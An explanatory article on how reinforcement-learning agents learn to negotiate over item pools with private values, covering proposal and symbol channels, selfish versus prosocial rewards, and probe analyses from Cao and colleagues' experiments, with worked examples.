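# Negotiation between reinforcement-learning agents that exchange messages and offers over items they value differently

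## What is the bargaining game, and how do the agents learn to play it?

Automated negotiation is the study of computer programs that bargain with each other, or with people, over terms on which their interests partly conflict. In one line of this work, the programs start with no knowledge of bargaining and acquire it through reinforcement learning, in which a program, or agent, tries actions, receives a number as a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Two such agents negotiate over how to divide a collection of items. Each has private values for the items and can make offers or send messages, and the game ends when one of them accepts an offer. The agents compete because each item can go to only one of them, but some divisions leave both well off because they value the items differently.

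Multi-issue bargaining is the older name for tasks like this, in which a single agreement has to settle several things. Gratch, DeVault and colleagues, in *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans*, describe it as a de facto standard for teaching and research in both the social and computer sciences. OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games, lists two forms of it in its catalogue, *Available games*. In *Emergent communication through negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) let the agents send strings of symbols with no preset meaning alongside concrete offers, and looked at whether the symbols came to mean anything.

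### One negotiation, scored

In one transcript from their experiments, the item pool (the quantities to be divided) was five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, written [5,5,1]. For Agent A, which moves first, each pepper was worth 8 points, each cherry 7 and the strawberry 1. For Agent B, the values were 8, 3 and 2. These values per unit are the agents' utilities, and neither agent could see the other's.

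On turn 4, B asked for four peppers and one cherry, [4,1,0]. If A accepts, B receives 4×8 + 1×3 = 35 points. A receives the rest (one pepper, four cherries and the strawberry), worth 1×8 + 4×7 + 1×1 = 37 points. Their combined score is 72.

The sum of both agents' values is largest when each item goes to the agent that values it more. The cherries go to A for 35 points, the strawberry goes to B for 2, and the peppers can go to either agent for 40, since both value a pepper at 8, for a total of 77. The joint reward share is the sum of both agents' values divided by the largest sum possible in that game, which here is 72/77, or about 0.94.

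It took the agents four turns to get there, and the earlier offers are worth scoring too.

| Turn | Agent making the offer | Asks for | Points to A if accepted | Points to B if accepted | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | [3,4,4] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | [4,2,0] | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| 3 | A | [3,4,0] | 52 | 21 | 73 |
| 4 | B | [4,1,0] | 37 | 35 | 72 |

A opened by requesting four strawberries from a pool that held one. Such an offer is invalid, and both agents would have scored nothing if B had accepted it. B instead asked for a little more than half of the points. A countered with a request that would have left B with 21 points, and B then repeated its first request minus one cherry.

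Economists more often judge a deal by whether it is Pareto efficient than by the sum of the agents' scores. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) defines a deal as Pareto efficient if neither agent's score can go up without the other's going down. B's request on turn 2 is not Pareto efficient, because giving B all five peppers and A everything else would raise A's score from 30 to 36 and B's from 38 to 40. A's counter-offer on turn 3 is also inefficient, though less so. A could have taken two peppers, all five cherries and the strawberry, which would have kept its own score at 52 and raised B's to 24.

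B's last request, the deal worth 72 points, is Pareto efficient because no other division gives A at least 37 points and B at least 35. The two can collect the full 77 only if A gets every cherry and B gets the strawberry, which leaves the peppers to divide. If A gets no peppers, it scores 35, two points less than in the deal. If A gets one pepper, it scores 43, but B drops to 34. The previous offer, worth 73, is not efficient. A high joint reward share and Pareto efficiency usually go together, but a pair of agents can achieve one without the other.

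### The rules

Before each game, the environment draws a quantity from 0 to 5 for each of three item types, uniformly at random. It then draws each agent's utility per unit of each type, from 0 to 10, with at least one utility above zero. Agent A acts on odd turns and agent B on even ones. In each offer, an agent states what it wants for itself, and the partner gets the rest. Either agent can end the game by accepting the other's most recent offer.

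If A's request is p, the pool is i and the utilities are u_A and u_B, then B's acceptance pays

R_A = u_A · p and R_B = u_B · (i − p),

where the dot means multiplying quantity by value for each type and adding up. The same formula applies with the letters swapped when A accepts a request of B's. Acceptance of an invalid request pays both agents zero. So does running out of turns. There is no penalty for delay as such: a deal on turn 3 pays exactly what the same deal would pay on turn 9, provided the game lasts that long.

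Cao and colleagues set a random turn limit for each game, between 4 and 10, using a roughly bell-shaped distribution (a truncated Poisson) with a mean of 7. They did this because a fixed, known limit of ten had let agent A hold out for a lopsided final offer. The concern comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021), which later rebuilt the negotiation game, adopts a description of it as an ultimatum game with several turns.

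The task comes from a role-play in *Toward Natural Turn-Taking in a Virtual Human Negotiation Agent* (DeVault, Mell and Gratch, 2015), in which two people divided a storage locker of paintings, lamps and records, each with their own private payoffs. Lewis and colleagues adapted it into a game in which people divided books, hats and balls by typed chat. Cao and colleagues kept the private payoffs but replaced the English messages with numerical offers and arbitrary symbols.

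In the chat version of the game, Lewis and colleagues fixed the value of the whole pool at 10 for each player and made sure that some items had value to both, so that no game could give both players the maximum. Cao and colleagues drew the utilities freely, which affects everything the agents later learn. Some of their games contain almost no conflict, since A may care only for peppers and B only for cherries. In others, the two agents rank the items alike, and almost any gain for one is a loss for the other. Noukhovitch and colleagues point out that the game is never strictly zero-sum as long as the utilities differ, but that a given draw can be much closer to pure competition than to pure cooperation. Each agent sees only its own utilities, so it cannot tell which sort of game it is in.

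### Two channels, open or closed

The proposal channel shows the partner the request itself, which is three numbers from 0 to 5. The request is binding, so once the partner accepts it, the environment carries it out even if the agent that made it would by then prefer something else.

In the linguistic channel, an agent sends a string of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of eleven. The symbols have no meaning before training. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, call this sort of communication emergent because the agents develop meanings and rules of use, if they ever do, through play. Each utility takes one of eleven values, so an agent could in principle use one symbol for each of its three utilities and the other three for its request. Message length would therefore not explain a failure to communicate anything useful in symbols.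 The proposal channel is much narrower, with 6×6×6 = 216 possible requests.

Economists call messages like these cheap talk. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, gives the standard definition of cheap talk as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Sending a string of symbols doesn't reduce an agent's points or commit it to anything, and the symbols need not relate to the request it makes next. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides from an MIT course, gives the formal condition that messages are irrelevant to the payoff, so they can affect what agents earn only by influencing how an agent acts.

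Such messages can still be useful. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two opinions they find among fellow economists: that communication generally brings people to efficient outcomes, and that nobody should ever believe a message that can be sent without penalty. The pepper game shows why the truth might lie in between. If B could convey that cherries are worth little to it, the pair could find the efficient trade on the first turn. But B also has a reason to exaggerate how much it values cherries, so that giving them up looks like a concession that A should match with peppers.

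A visible offer, unlike a string of symbols, is risky because the partner may accept it, though a rejected offer carries no penalty. An agent that bluffs by asking for cherries it hardly values may end up with them. The partner can therefore learn something about the sender's utilities from an offer that it can't automatically learn from a string of symbols.

Cao and colleagues trained pairs of agents with only the proposal channel open, only the linguistic channel, both, or neither. When a channel is closed, the partner receives the same dummy symbol every turn instead of the actual proposal or message, so the channel carries no information.

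When the proposal channel is closed, the agents still make proposals, and these still decide the payoff, but neither agent can see the other's. ASAPP Research's *emergent-comms-negotiation* (2017), an independent reimplementation of the game, describes the setting in the same way.

If the proposal channel had been closed on turn 4 of the pepper game, B would still have made a request and A's acceptance would still have turned it into points, but A would have had to decide without seeing the request. Accepting a hidden request for [4,1,0] would give A its 37 points, while accepting one for [5,5,1] would give it none. With the linguistic channel open, A would see a string of symbols from B, but the rules don't require them to match the request. If A refused, it would have to make its own request, which B would have to accept or refuse without seeing it. The configuration with symbols alone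 is thus a demanding test of language, because the agents can learn about each other's current request only from the symbols, and an agent that believes false ones immediately loses points.

### Selfish and prosocial rewards

The rules fix how many points each agent ends up with. What an agent learns to do depends on which points count as its reward, and Cao and colleagues used two schemes. A selfish agent has for its reward the value of its own share and nothing else. A prosocial agent has the sum of both agents' values. Both are cases of one formula,

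R = αR_A + βR_B,

written here for agent A. With α = 1 and β = 0 the agent is selfish, and with α = β = 1 it is prosocial.

On turn 3 of the pepper game, A offered a division worth 52 to itself and 21 to B. A selfish B has good reason to hold out for more, and the offer on turn 4 was worth 35 to it. To a prosocial B, the offer on turn 3 is worth 73 and the one on turn 4 is worth 72, so it should have accepted the first. Two prosocial agents don't disagree over who gets what, but they still have to find the best division, which depends on both agents' utilities, and each agent knows only its own.

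Raw points would make an awkward training signal because a pool of fifteen valuable items is worth many times more than a pool of two, so Cao and colleagues rescaled every reward to lie between 0 and 1. They divided a selfish agent's points by what the whole pool was worth to that agent. The pool in the pepper game is worth 76 to A and 57 to B, so the deal on turn 4 gives A 37/76, or 0.49, and B 35/57, or 0.61. For prosocial agents, they divided the two agents' combined points by the highest combined total possible, which gives the 0.94 calculated above.

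The two selfish agents' shares add up to 1.10. If the agents had identical utilities, the total could not exceed 1. The extra 0.10 arises because A got most of the cherries and B most of the peppers, and peppers make up a larger part of the pool's value for B than for A. A selfish agent's 0.6 is not directly comparable with a prosocial pair's 0.9, because the denominators differ. To allow comparison, Cao and colleagues report the joint reward share for both schemes.

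### The parts of an agent

Each agent is a neural network that receives three inputs on its turn: the item context (six numbers giving the pool and the agent's own utilities), the message its partner sent on the previous turn, and the partner's previous request. Either of the last two may be a dummy.

The network turns each number or symbol into a vector, using one lookup table for numbers and another for symbols. The tables are separate because a 3 means three items whether it appears in the pool or in a request, while a symbol in a message has no such meaning. Three encoders then read the three inputs. Each encoder is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of network that reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary of it. The agent joins the three summaries and passes them through one more layer to produce a single vector, its hidden state for that turn.

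Three policies work from the hidden state. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action.

- The termination policy gives one probability, that of accepting the partner's last request and ending the game.
- The utterance policy is another LSTM, which produces the message symbol by symbol, each choice depending on the symbols before it.
- The proposal policy consists of three small networks, one for each item type, and each of them spreads its probability over the quantities 0 to 5.

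The proposal networks can ask for any quantity up to five, even when the pool holds fewer, so the agents have to learn from experience that impossible requests earn nothing. An agent choosing its requests at random would make a valid one only about one time in five. The trained agent A that asked for four strawberries had evidently not learnt this completely, or had learnt that an impossible opening request did little harm because B would refuse it.

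Separate parts of the network produce the message and the request, and these parts share only a hidden state. No component checks the message against the request, so if the agents are honest, it must be because honesty earned them more reward during training.

The agents also have very little memory. Cao and colleagues list only the three inputs, so the hidden state reflects the partner's latest move and nothing earlier. An agent has no record of its own previous request, the number of turns that have gone by, or past games against the same partner. When both channels are closed, its inputs stay the same from one of its turns to the next, and so do the probabilities of its actions. The two networks in the transcript are each reacting to one offer at a time, even though they seem to be giving ground step by step.

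### Learning from the score

Cao and colleagues trained each pair of agents for 500,000 rounds, with a batch of 128 games in each round, or 64 million games in total. They regularly tested them on another 640 games that the agents never trained on, and they repeated the experiments with self-interested agents from 20 different random starting points. During training an agent samples its actions according to their probabilities, but in the tests it always takes the most probable action.

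The learning rule is REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods for training a policy directly from reward. Lazaridou and Baroni summarise it as raising the weight of actions that led to a positive reward and lowering the weight of others. In symbols, after a game with reward R the agent shifts its parameters in the direction

(R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(a),

where the sum runs over all the actions a that the agent took in that game, π(a) is the probability it gave each of them, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The number b is the baseline, a moving average of recent rewards.

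The baseline makes each update depend on whether a game went better than the agent's recent games. Rewards in this game are never negative, so without the baseline even a poor deal would make every move that led to it more likely, though by less than a good deal would. Lewis and colleagues, who trained their chat agents with the same rule, subtracted a running average for this reason and note that it can also make the estimates less noisy.

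Suppose the baseline is 0.50 and an agent finishes a game with a scaled reward of 0.80. The difference is +0.30, so everything the agent did in that game becomes a little more likely. The baseline then moves towards the new result. With a weight of 0.7 on the old value and 0.3 on the new one, it becomes 0.7×0.50 + 0.3×0.80 = 0.59. If the agent earns 0.40 in the next game, the difference is −0.19, and its moves in that game become less likely. If the baseline had been 0.30, the same reward of 0.40 would have made those moves more likely.

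Each update is small. Suppose an agent accepted an offer in the first of those games when its probability of accepting was 50 per cent. With a step size of 0.1 (chosen here for easy arithmetic), the difference of +0.30 raises that probability to about 50.4 per cent. The real update combines all 128 games in the batch, some of which will lower the probability.

The rule also assigns credit crudely. The final reward scales the update to every choice the agent made in the game, including each symbol of each message, each quantity in each request, and each decision to go on. A pointless message therefore becomes more likely if it was sent in the same game as a good offer that earned points. These accidents cancel out only over many games, leaving the behaviour that raises the reward on average. Requests affect the reward fairly directly, because an accepted request is the deal. Symbols affect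 it only through the partner's response. A symbol can raise its sender's reward only if the partner has already begun to respond to it, but the partner has reason to respond only if the symbol already carries some information. Sending informative symbols and responding to them therefore have to develop together from random behaviour.

The agents exchange discrete symbols, so training corrections can't pass from one agent to the other. If they exchanged continuous signals, a designer could send corrections back through the connection, and the pair would learn like a single large network. With discrete symbols, as Lazaridou and Baroni observe, each agent treats its partner as part of the environment and has no access to the partner's internal states. Researchers who study learning in games call such an agent a naive learner, because it improves its own reward as though the other agent were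 fixed, even though the other agent is learning too. This applies to both selfish and prosocial agents, since prosocial agents share a reward but are still two networks that learn separately.

Cao and colleagues added one more term to what each agent maximises. The full objective for agent i is

E[R_i] + λH(π_i),

the expected reward plus a bonus for entropy. Entropy, H, measures how spread out the probabilities are. An agent that accepts offers half of the time has an entropy of 0.69 on that decision, and one that accepts 99 per cent of the time has 0.06. The bonus pays agents for keeping their options open, so that they do not settle on the first habit that earns anything. The weight λ sets how much it pays.

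The results are sensitive to that weight. In ASAPP Research's reimplementation, selfish agents with both channels open reached a reward of only about 0.25 when the weight was 0.5 for the decision to end the game and 0.01 for requests. With the weights cut to 0.05 and 0.005, the reward passed 0.80 and was still rising. At a weight of 0.5, an agent that accepts or rejects at random with equal probability earns a bonus of about 0.35, while the whole reward from the game cannot exceed 1, so the bonus could plausibly keep agents from learning to negotiate. Yet prosocial agents reached about 0.96 with the same high weights. Each setting was run only one to three times, too few to rank the settings with confidence, but the results suggest that a failure to negotiate can come from the training setup as well as from the agents' incentives. Noukhovitch and colleagues report that the original code is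 not public, which makes this harder to check.

### When neither agent has reason to change

When two agents learn at once, it is not obvious when either has finished learning. A's best way of making offers depends on which offers B accepts, and that changes in response to A's offers. One natural candidate for a stopping point is the Nash equilibrium from game theory. A strategy here is a complete rule for what to do, given the pool, the agent's own utilities and whatever the partner has shown. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither agent could raise its own expected reward by changing its strategy while the other kept its own.

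A Nash equilibrium can be bad for both agents. If each agent asks for the entire pool on every turn and never accepts an offer, both score zero in every game. This is still a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. If only A starts accepting, it gets nothing, because B has asked for everything. If only A starts making generous offers, B refuses them. The outcome is also about as far from Pareto efficient as the rules allow. In the pepper game, both agents would be better off if A got a single pepper and B got the rest.

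Agents that learn by REINFORCE also have trouble leaving such a corner, because every game gives zero reward. The baseline b falls to zero too, so R − b is zero whatever the agents do, and the reward gives them no direction in which to move. The entropy bonus can get them out, because it keeps making their action probabilities more even until one agent occasionally makes a smaller request and the other accepts it.

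## How good a deal can the agents reach without words?

A joint reward share is hard to interpret unless we know what the agents could earn without negotiating. That baseline is easy to calculate from the rules for drawing utilities, and it is surprisingly high.

### What one agent can achieve alone

Each utility is a whole number from 0 to 10, all equally likely, so an item is worth 5 points on average to either agent. The agents' combined score is highest when each item goes to the agent that values it more. The larger of the two values is at least k with probability 1 − (k/11)². Summing these probabilities for k from 1 to 10 gives an average of 10 − 385/121 = 6.82 points per item.

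If one agent takes the whole pool, each item yields 5 points on average, and the joint reward share is about 5/6.82 = 0.73. Tossing a coin for each item would give the same average, because neither method depends on which agent values the item more.

Now suppose that agent A keeps only the types it values at 5 or more and leaves the rest to B. Six of the eleven possible values pass the test, and they average 7.5. In the other five cases the items go to B, which values them at 5 on average. The expected yield per item is

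(6/11) × 7.5 + (5/11) × 5 = 6.36,

and 6.36/6.82 is about 0.93. An agent that consults nothing but its own utilities can therefore close three quarters of the gap between careless and perfect division, with no talk and no knowledge of its partner.

Both benchmarks are ratios of averages, while the experimental scores are averages of each game's ratio, so the benchmarks and scores are only roughly comparable. For example, in a pool with a single item type, averaging the ratios from each game gives 0.73 for taking everything and 0.91 for the sorting rule.

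### Hidden offers and visible offers

Cao and colleagues report the following scores under the random turn limit, averaged over 20 training runs with 128 games each. The linguistic channel was closed throughout. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Agents | Offers | Joint reward share | Middle half of scores | Average turns | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Hidden | 0.77 ± 0.22 | 0.62 to 0.97 | 3.00 | 0.73, one agent takes everything |
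| Selfish | Visible | 0.87 ± 0.11 | 0.81 to 0.95 | 3.55 | 0.93, one agent sorts by its own values |
| Prosocial | Hidden | 0.95 ± 0.11 | 0.93 to 1.00 | 2.27 | 0.93, one agent sorts by its own values |
| Prosocial | Visible | 0.93 ± 0.10 | 0.89 to 1.00 | 3.10 | 0.93, one agent sorts by its own values |

Selfish agents that could not see each other's offers did about as well as the crudest benchmark predicts because, as it assumes, one agent took nearly all the items. According to Noukhovitch and colleagues, this was agent B in the original experiment and agent A in their reproduction, which they attribute to the advantage of moving first. An agent whose request is hidden has no reason to leave its partner anything, since the partner cannot refuse a greedy request while accepting a modest one.

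The small excess over 0.73 probably comes from agents leaving their partners the items they themselves value at zero. If an agent takes everything except those items, the benchmark rises to 0.80. The agent neither gains nor loses by leaving them, so training doesn't consistently push it to do so. Cao and colleagues included the silent condition with this strategy in mind, because they suspected that it might do unexpectedly well for prosocial agents.

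With visible offers, the selfish agents' average score rose by 0.10, and nearly all of the improvement was in low-scoring games. The 25th-percentile score rose from 0.62 to 0.81, while the 75th-percentile score slipped from 0.97 to 0.95. When one agent takes the whole pool, the outcome is excellent if that agent values the items more and poor if it doesn't. A partner that can see the offer can refuse the poor deals. The selfish agents still fell short of the 0.93 that a single considerate agent could secure by itself.

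Prosocial agents with hidden offers slightly exceeded 0.93. They can do this without exchanging any information about their values, because B knows its own utilities when it decides whether to accept. Suppose A always sorts by its own values and the pool holds equal numbers of each type. If B values every type at 5, it should accept, since A's sorting yields an average of 6.36 points per item and B's own sorting would yield 5. If B values the types at 10, 0 and 10, it should refuse and claim the first and third, which yields an average of 8.3 points per item instead of 7.1. A pair in which B always makes the better choice would reach about 0.96.

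The turn counts fit such a habit. If they include the turn on which an agent accepts, no game can end before turn 2, and an average of 2.27 means B accepted A's opening request in at least 73 per cent of games. The averages don't show whether B chose according to its utilities or different pairs had fallen into different routines.

### What an offer gives away

An agent that sees an offer knows what it would receive by accepting, which is all it needs to turn down a bad deal. The offer also gives some clue to what the sender wants. Two selfish agents played the pepper game with only the proposal channel open, and their offers gave both good and bad clues. The pool was [5,5,1], A's utilities were 8, 7 and 1, and B's were 8, 3 and 2.

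A's invalid request for [3,4,4] on turn 1 was a poor guide to its values. A asked for as many strawberries as cherries, though a strawberry was worth 1 point to it and a cherry was worth 7.

B's reply on turn 2 was more informative. B asked for four of the five peppers, two cherries and no strawberry, which correctly suggests that B valued peppers well above cherries. This division would have given a joint reward share of 0.88.

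On turn 3, A again asked for three peppers and four cherries but no longer asked for strawberries. This was its first possible request, and it would have raised the joint reward share to 0.95. It also reflected A's values better, because it left the strawberry to B.

B gave up one cherry on turn 4 and kept its claim to four peppers. The cherry was worth 3 points to B and 7 to A, while a pepper was worth 8 to each, so B conceded the right item. A then accepted, which gave the pair a joint reward share of 0.94. Of the 5 points the pair missed, 4 came from the one cherry B kept and 1 from the strawberry, which B left to A although B valued it more.

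B has no memory of earlier turns, so the only input that changed between its two moves was A's latest request. A's two requests differed only in the number of strawberries. If B took its most probable action both times, as agents do in the tests, it gave up a cherry because A had stopped asking for strawberries.

Across many games, Cao and colleagues found that the selfish agents made concessions. Agent A's final reward was 0.24 below the value of its first proposal, and B's was 0.18 below. In the pepper game, A's opening request was worth 0.74 of the pool and it ended with 0.49, while B's was worth 0.67 and it ended with 0.61. Over 1,280 games, the average joint reward share of the proposed division rose during the negotiation. Cao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agents adjusted their proposals to information from each other.

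That interpretation is plausible, but the rise alone doesn't establish it. An agent that starts by asking for nearly everything and then gives up the items it values least will move from about 0.73 towards 0.93 without learning anything about its partner. It could do this with one fixed rule for its opening move, when it has seen no offer, and a more modest rule for every later move. The later averages also come only from games that had not already ended, which may differ from the rest.

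Agents built to infer their partner's values explicitly provide better evidence that offers reveal private values. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, trained such agents on the books, hats and balls version of the game with offers only. The agents plan by searching through possible continuations of the game, which requires a guess at the partner's values. A neural network makes this guess from the agent's own values and the public history of the game, giving a probability for each set of values the partner might have. Early in training, these guesses were about as useful as treating every possible set as equally likely. After more games, the agents performed as well as agents that had the exact probabilities.

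It also matters that each offer covers the whole pool, because a request like B's [4,1,0] can trade cherries for peppers in a single move. In *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025) studied bargaining over several goods where both sides know the largest total gain available but not which division produces it. They show in theory and in laboratory experiments that efficient trade is possible despite the private information. If the parties instead negotiate over each good separately, every equilibrium is inefficient. Cao and colleagues' agents face a harder problem in one respect, because neither knows the largest possible sum. Jackson and colleagues extend their analysis to cases where the parties know the total only approximately or not at all.

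### Why visible offers did not help prosocial agents

Prosocial agents stand to gain from using the clues in each other's offers, yet they scored 0.93 with visible offers and 0.95 with hidden ones. The gap is small, and Cao and colleagues report no test of whether it would persist in new training runs. ASAPP Research's reimplementation points weakly the same way, with about 0.91 for visible offers and at least 0.90, still rising, for hidden ones. At least, seeing the offers did not bring the expected improvement.

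The proposal channel itself can't be the obstacle, because two agents with the same reward could ignore each other's offers and play as they would if the offers were hidden. Their best strategy with visible offers is therefore at least as good as their best one with hidden offers.

It should in fact be a good deal better. Suppose that A opens by requesting the types it values at 5 or more. B now knows that A's value for each requested type averages 7.5 and that its value for each of the others averages 2. B can refuse and make a new request, taking a type that A wanted only if its own value is 8 or more, and a type that A left only if its own value is above 2. A then accepts. The expected yield is

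(6/11) × 7.91 + (5/11) × 5.27 = 6.71

points per item, or about 0.98 of the maximum. The whole exchange takes three turns, and even the shortest game allows four.

The agents did not find this strategy, perhaps partly because an offer has to serve two purposes. A's opening request in the example gives B information about A's preferences, but B can also accept it immediately for a respectable 0.93. B has to learn to refuse a decent deal, which helps only once B can infer A's preferences from the request and A has learnt to accept B's counteroffer. Until then, refusing adds turns and the risk of running out of them. Cao and colleagues compare the skill the agents need to bidding in bridge, where partners use bids that count in the game to describe their hands.

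The authors' explanation is that the agents were slowly learning to reuse offers as signals. They point out that prosocial agents did better with visible offers than with hidden ones when every game allowed the full ten turns. Longer games would give the agents more chances to recover from a poor exchange, so this result fits a difficulty in learning better than a limit on what offers can convey. With symbols instead of visible offers, the same prosocial agents reached 0.99 under the random turn limit.

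### Equal shares and large totals

Cao and colleagues conclude that selfish agents with visible offers learn to negotiate "fairly", meaning that the two agents receive roughly equal rewards. Each reward is measured as a fraction of what the whole pool is worth to that agent. Both fractions were above one half, which is possible because each agent tends to keep the items it values and give away those it doesn't. Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found a nearly even split, with agent A slightly ahead.

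An equal division in this sense does not always produce a large total. Suppose the pool has four peppers and four cherries, and A values them at 10 and 8 points each while B values them at 3 and 4. A values both types more, so the total is largest, at 72 points, when A gets everything. If A takes the peppers and B the cherries, A gets 40 of its possible 72 points (0.56) and B gets 16 of its possible 28 (0.57). The fractions are almost equal, but the total is only 56 of the possible 72 points, a joint reward share of 0.78.

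The second deal is Pareto efficient, and a selfish B should prefer it to the first. So when selfish agents score 0.87, part of the missing 0.13 is waste, like the misplaced strawberry in the pepper game, but part is joint reward given up so that both agents get a share they will accept. The joint reward share doesn't distinguish the two, and it favours prosocial agents because it measures exactly what they are trained to maximise.

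In other games the two aims are compatible. The pepper agents could have given A all five cherries and one pepper, and B four peppers and the strawberry. That split would have produced the full 77 points and given A 0.57 of the pool's value and B 0.60, a more even division than the 0.49 and 0.61 they agreed on.

People playing for money also do well with offers alone. Li and colleagues paired people in a game where the pool was worth 10 points to each player, and paid them for every point. The pairs agreed in 482 of 483 games and earned an average of 6.93 points per player, so they were finding trades that benefited both. People who bargained by typed chat in the study by Lewis and colleagues earned an average of 60 per cent of the available reward, according to Cao and colleagues. The participants and payments differed between the two studies, so the comparison doesn't show that chatting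 led to worse deals.

To play against people, Li and colleagues selected a "cooperative" agent and a "fair" agent from more than 100 trained candidates. The cooperative agent produced the largest total in games among the agents, and the fair agent produced the least inequality. Against people, the fair agent earned 5.98 points on average and its human partners earned 7.39, the widest gap for any of the five agents tested. Averaged across both players, its games also had the highest score, 6.69 points compared with 6.44 for the cooperative agent, though the confidence intervals overlap.

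## When do words tell the partner what an agent wants?

The prosocial agents that Cao and colleagues trained did best when they could exchange symbols but could not see each other's offers. Their average joint reward share was 0.99 in that case, 0.95 when they could do neither, and 0.92 when they could do both.

### A small gain over silence

The symbols raised the score by only 0.04 because silent prosocial agents can already divide a pool quite well using their own utilities. This left little room for improvement, and the symbols closed about four fifths of the gap.

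Messages had a larger effect on the spread of the scores. The standard deviation fell from 0.11 to 0.02, so the poor divisions that silent agents sometimes made almost disappeared. The low spread also suggests that success did not depend on a lucky start. If one of the 20 training runs had failed to develop a useful code and stayed at 0.80 while the other 19 divided every pool perfectly, the average would still have been 0.99, but the standard deviation would have been about 0.04.

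The size of the gain depends on the rules. When every game allowed ten turns, silent agents scored only 0.85 and agents with symbols scored 0.95. Independent evidence for the gain is weaker. In ASAPP Research's reimplementation, prosocial agents with symbols alone reached about 0.83, with high variance, while silent agents reached at least 0.90. These few runs don't refute the original result, but they suggest that the code is not easy to learn. Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated only the experiments with selfish agents.

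### One agent reports and the other divides

Cao and colleagues found that the two agents settled into different roles. Agent B described its utilities in its messages, and agent A compared them with its own and divided the items. Agent A's messages hardly varied.

Only B needs to report its utilities for the agents to reach a perfect division. A already knows the pool and its own utilities, so it can then assign each item type to the agent that values it more. B can accept without knowing A's utilities or seeing A's request, because a prosocial A gains nothing by taking items that B values more.

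The full exchange takes four turns. A makes an opening request knowing nothing about B, B refuses and sends its report, A makes a better request, and B accepts. These games averaged 3.71 turns, compared with 2.27 for silent agents, which fits this pattern. Reversing the roles would take only three turns, because A could report on turn 1, B could divide the pool on turn 2, and A could accept on turn 3. But even the shortest games allowed four turns, so the agents had little reason to prefer the faster version.

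The symbol counts support this account of the roles. A used nearly the same symbols from game to game, and a constant message can't convey utilities that change with every game. To report its three utilities exactly, an agent has to distinguish 1,330 combinations, which takes about 10.4 bits. If an agent used one symbol 95 per cent of the time and divided the rest evenly among the other ten, it could convey less than half a bit per symbol, or under 3 bits in a six-symbol message.

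Variety in B's messages is weaker evidence, because random symbols vary too. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that the entropy of an agent's messages doesn't show that they are informative or that anyone responds to them.

### One strawberry

Cao and colleagues published a transcript that shows the two roles. The agents had four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry to divide. A valued each pepper at 1 point, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 9, while B valued them at 7, 0 and 10. The division with the highest combined score gives B the peppers and the strawberry and A the cherries, for a total of 4×7 + 5×7 + 1×10 = 73 points.

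A's first request was worth 72 points in total, so it must have been for all the cherries and the strawberry, [0,5,1], the only division of this pool with that value. B could not see the request, refused it and sent a message. A then asked for only the cherries, [0,5,0], which produces the full 73 points.

| A's hidden request | Points to A | Points to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0,5,1], before B's message | 44 | 28 | 72 |
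| [0,5,0], after B's message | 35 | 38 | 73 |

A gave up 9 points of its own so that B could gain 10, which only a prosocial agent has reason to do.

The gain is tiny because A's opening request was already nearly optimal. A would have made the same request by following the rule of keeping every item type worth 5 or more. That rule does much worse in other games. For example, if B had valued cherries at 10, A's keeping them would have lowered the pair's combined score by 15 points.

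The change in A's request is better evidence of communication than the extra point suggests. A has no memory of earlier turns and could not see B's offer, so B's message was the only new input. A's concession of a strawberry worth 9 makes much more sense if A had learnt from the message that B valued it at 10 than if A had a fixed habit of asking for less on its second move, whatever the message contained. B values the strawberry more than A does in only one game in eleven, and B's average utility for it is 5, so such a habit would give up 9 points for an expected 5. One transcript isn't enough to rule out a fixed habit, though, since it may have been chosen because it was a clear example.

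### Reading the symbols with a probe

Cao and colleagues used probe classifiers to find out what the messages contained across many games. A probe is a separate network trained to predict a hidden fact from recorded data. It takes no part in the negotiation and doesn't change the agents.

1. The trained agents play a set of games, and the researchers record their messages together with the pool, the utilities and the division that the agents accept.
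2. The probe receives the messages from some of these games and learns to predict the utilities or the accepted division. The researchers know the right answers and use them to correct it.
3. The researchers test the probe on games that it did not see during training.
4. They compare its accuracy with a baseline that doesn't use the information in the messages. If the probe does much better, the messages must contain something relevant.

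The results for prosocial agents with only the linguistic channel open were as follows.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy with the messages | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Agent B's utilities | 81% | about 20% |
| Agent A's utilities | 26% | about 20% |
| The accepted proposal | 80% | 57%, from the pool alone |

Cao and colleagues put chance accuracy for predicting the utilities at about 20 per cent. Guessing at random among eleven equally likely values would be right about 9 per cent of the time. By either standard, the messages revealed a great deal about B's utilities and little about A's.

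The accuracy for the accepted proposal fits the same account. Suppose that the probe predicts the quantity of one item type at a time, and that all the items of a type go to the agent that values them more, with ties going either way. One type in six has a quantity of zero, which leaves nothing to get wrong. For the others, knowing the pool gives only an even chance of naming the agent that gets them, so the overall accuracy should be

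1/6 + (5/6) × 0.50 = 0.58.

Now suppose that the probe also knows B's utilities but not A's. It can predict that B gets the types it values above 5 and A gets the types B values below 5. This is right for about 75 per cent of the types with items to divide, and the overall accuracy becomes

1/6 + (5/6) × 0.75 = 0.79.

The reported figures, 57 and 80 per cent, are close to what we would expect if the messages described B's utilities well and left out A's, although this calculation depends on the assumption about how the probe was scored.

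### Information that nobody uses

A probe can show that a message contains information, but not that the other agent uses it. The probe learns from correct answers that A never receives during play, so it may find patterns in B's symbols that A ignores.

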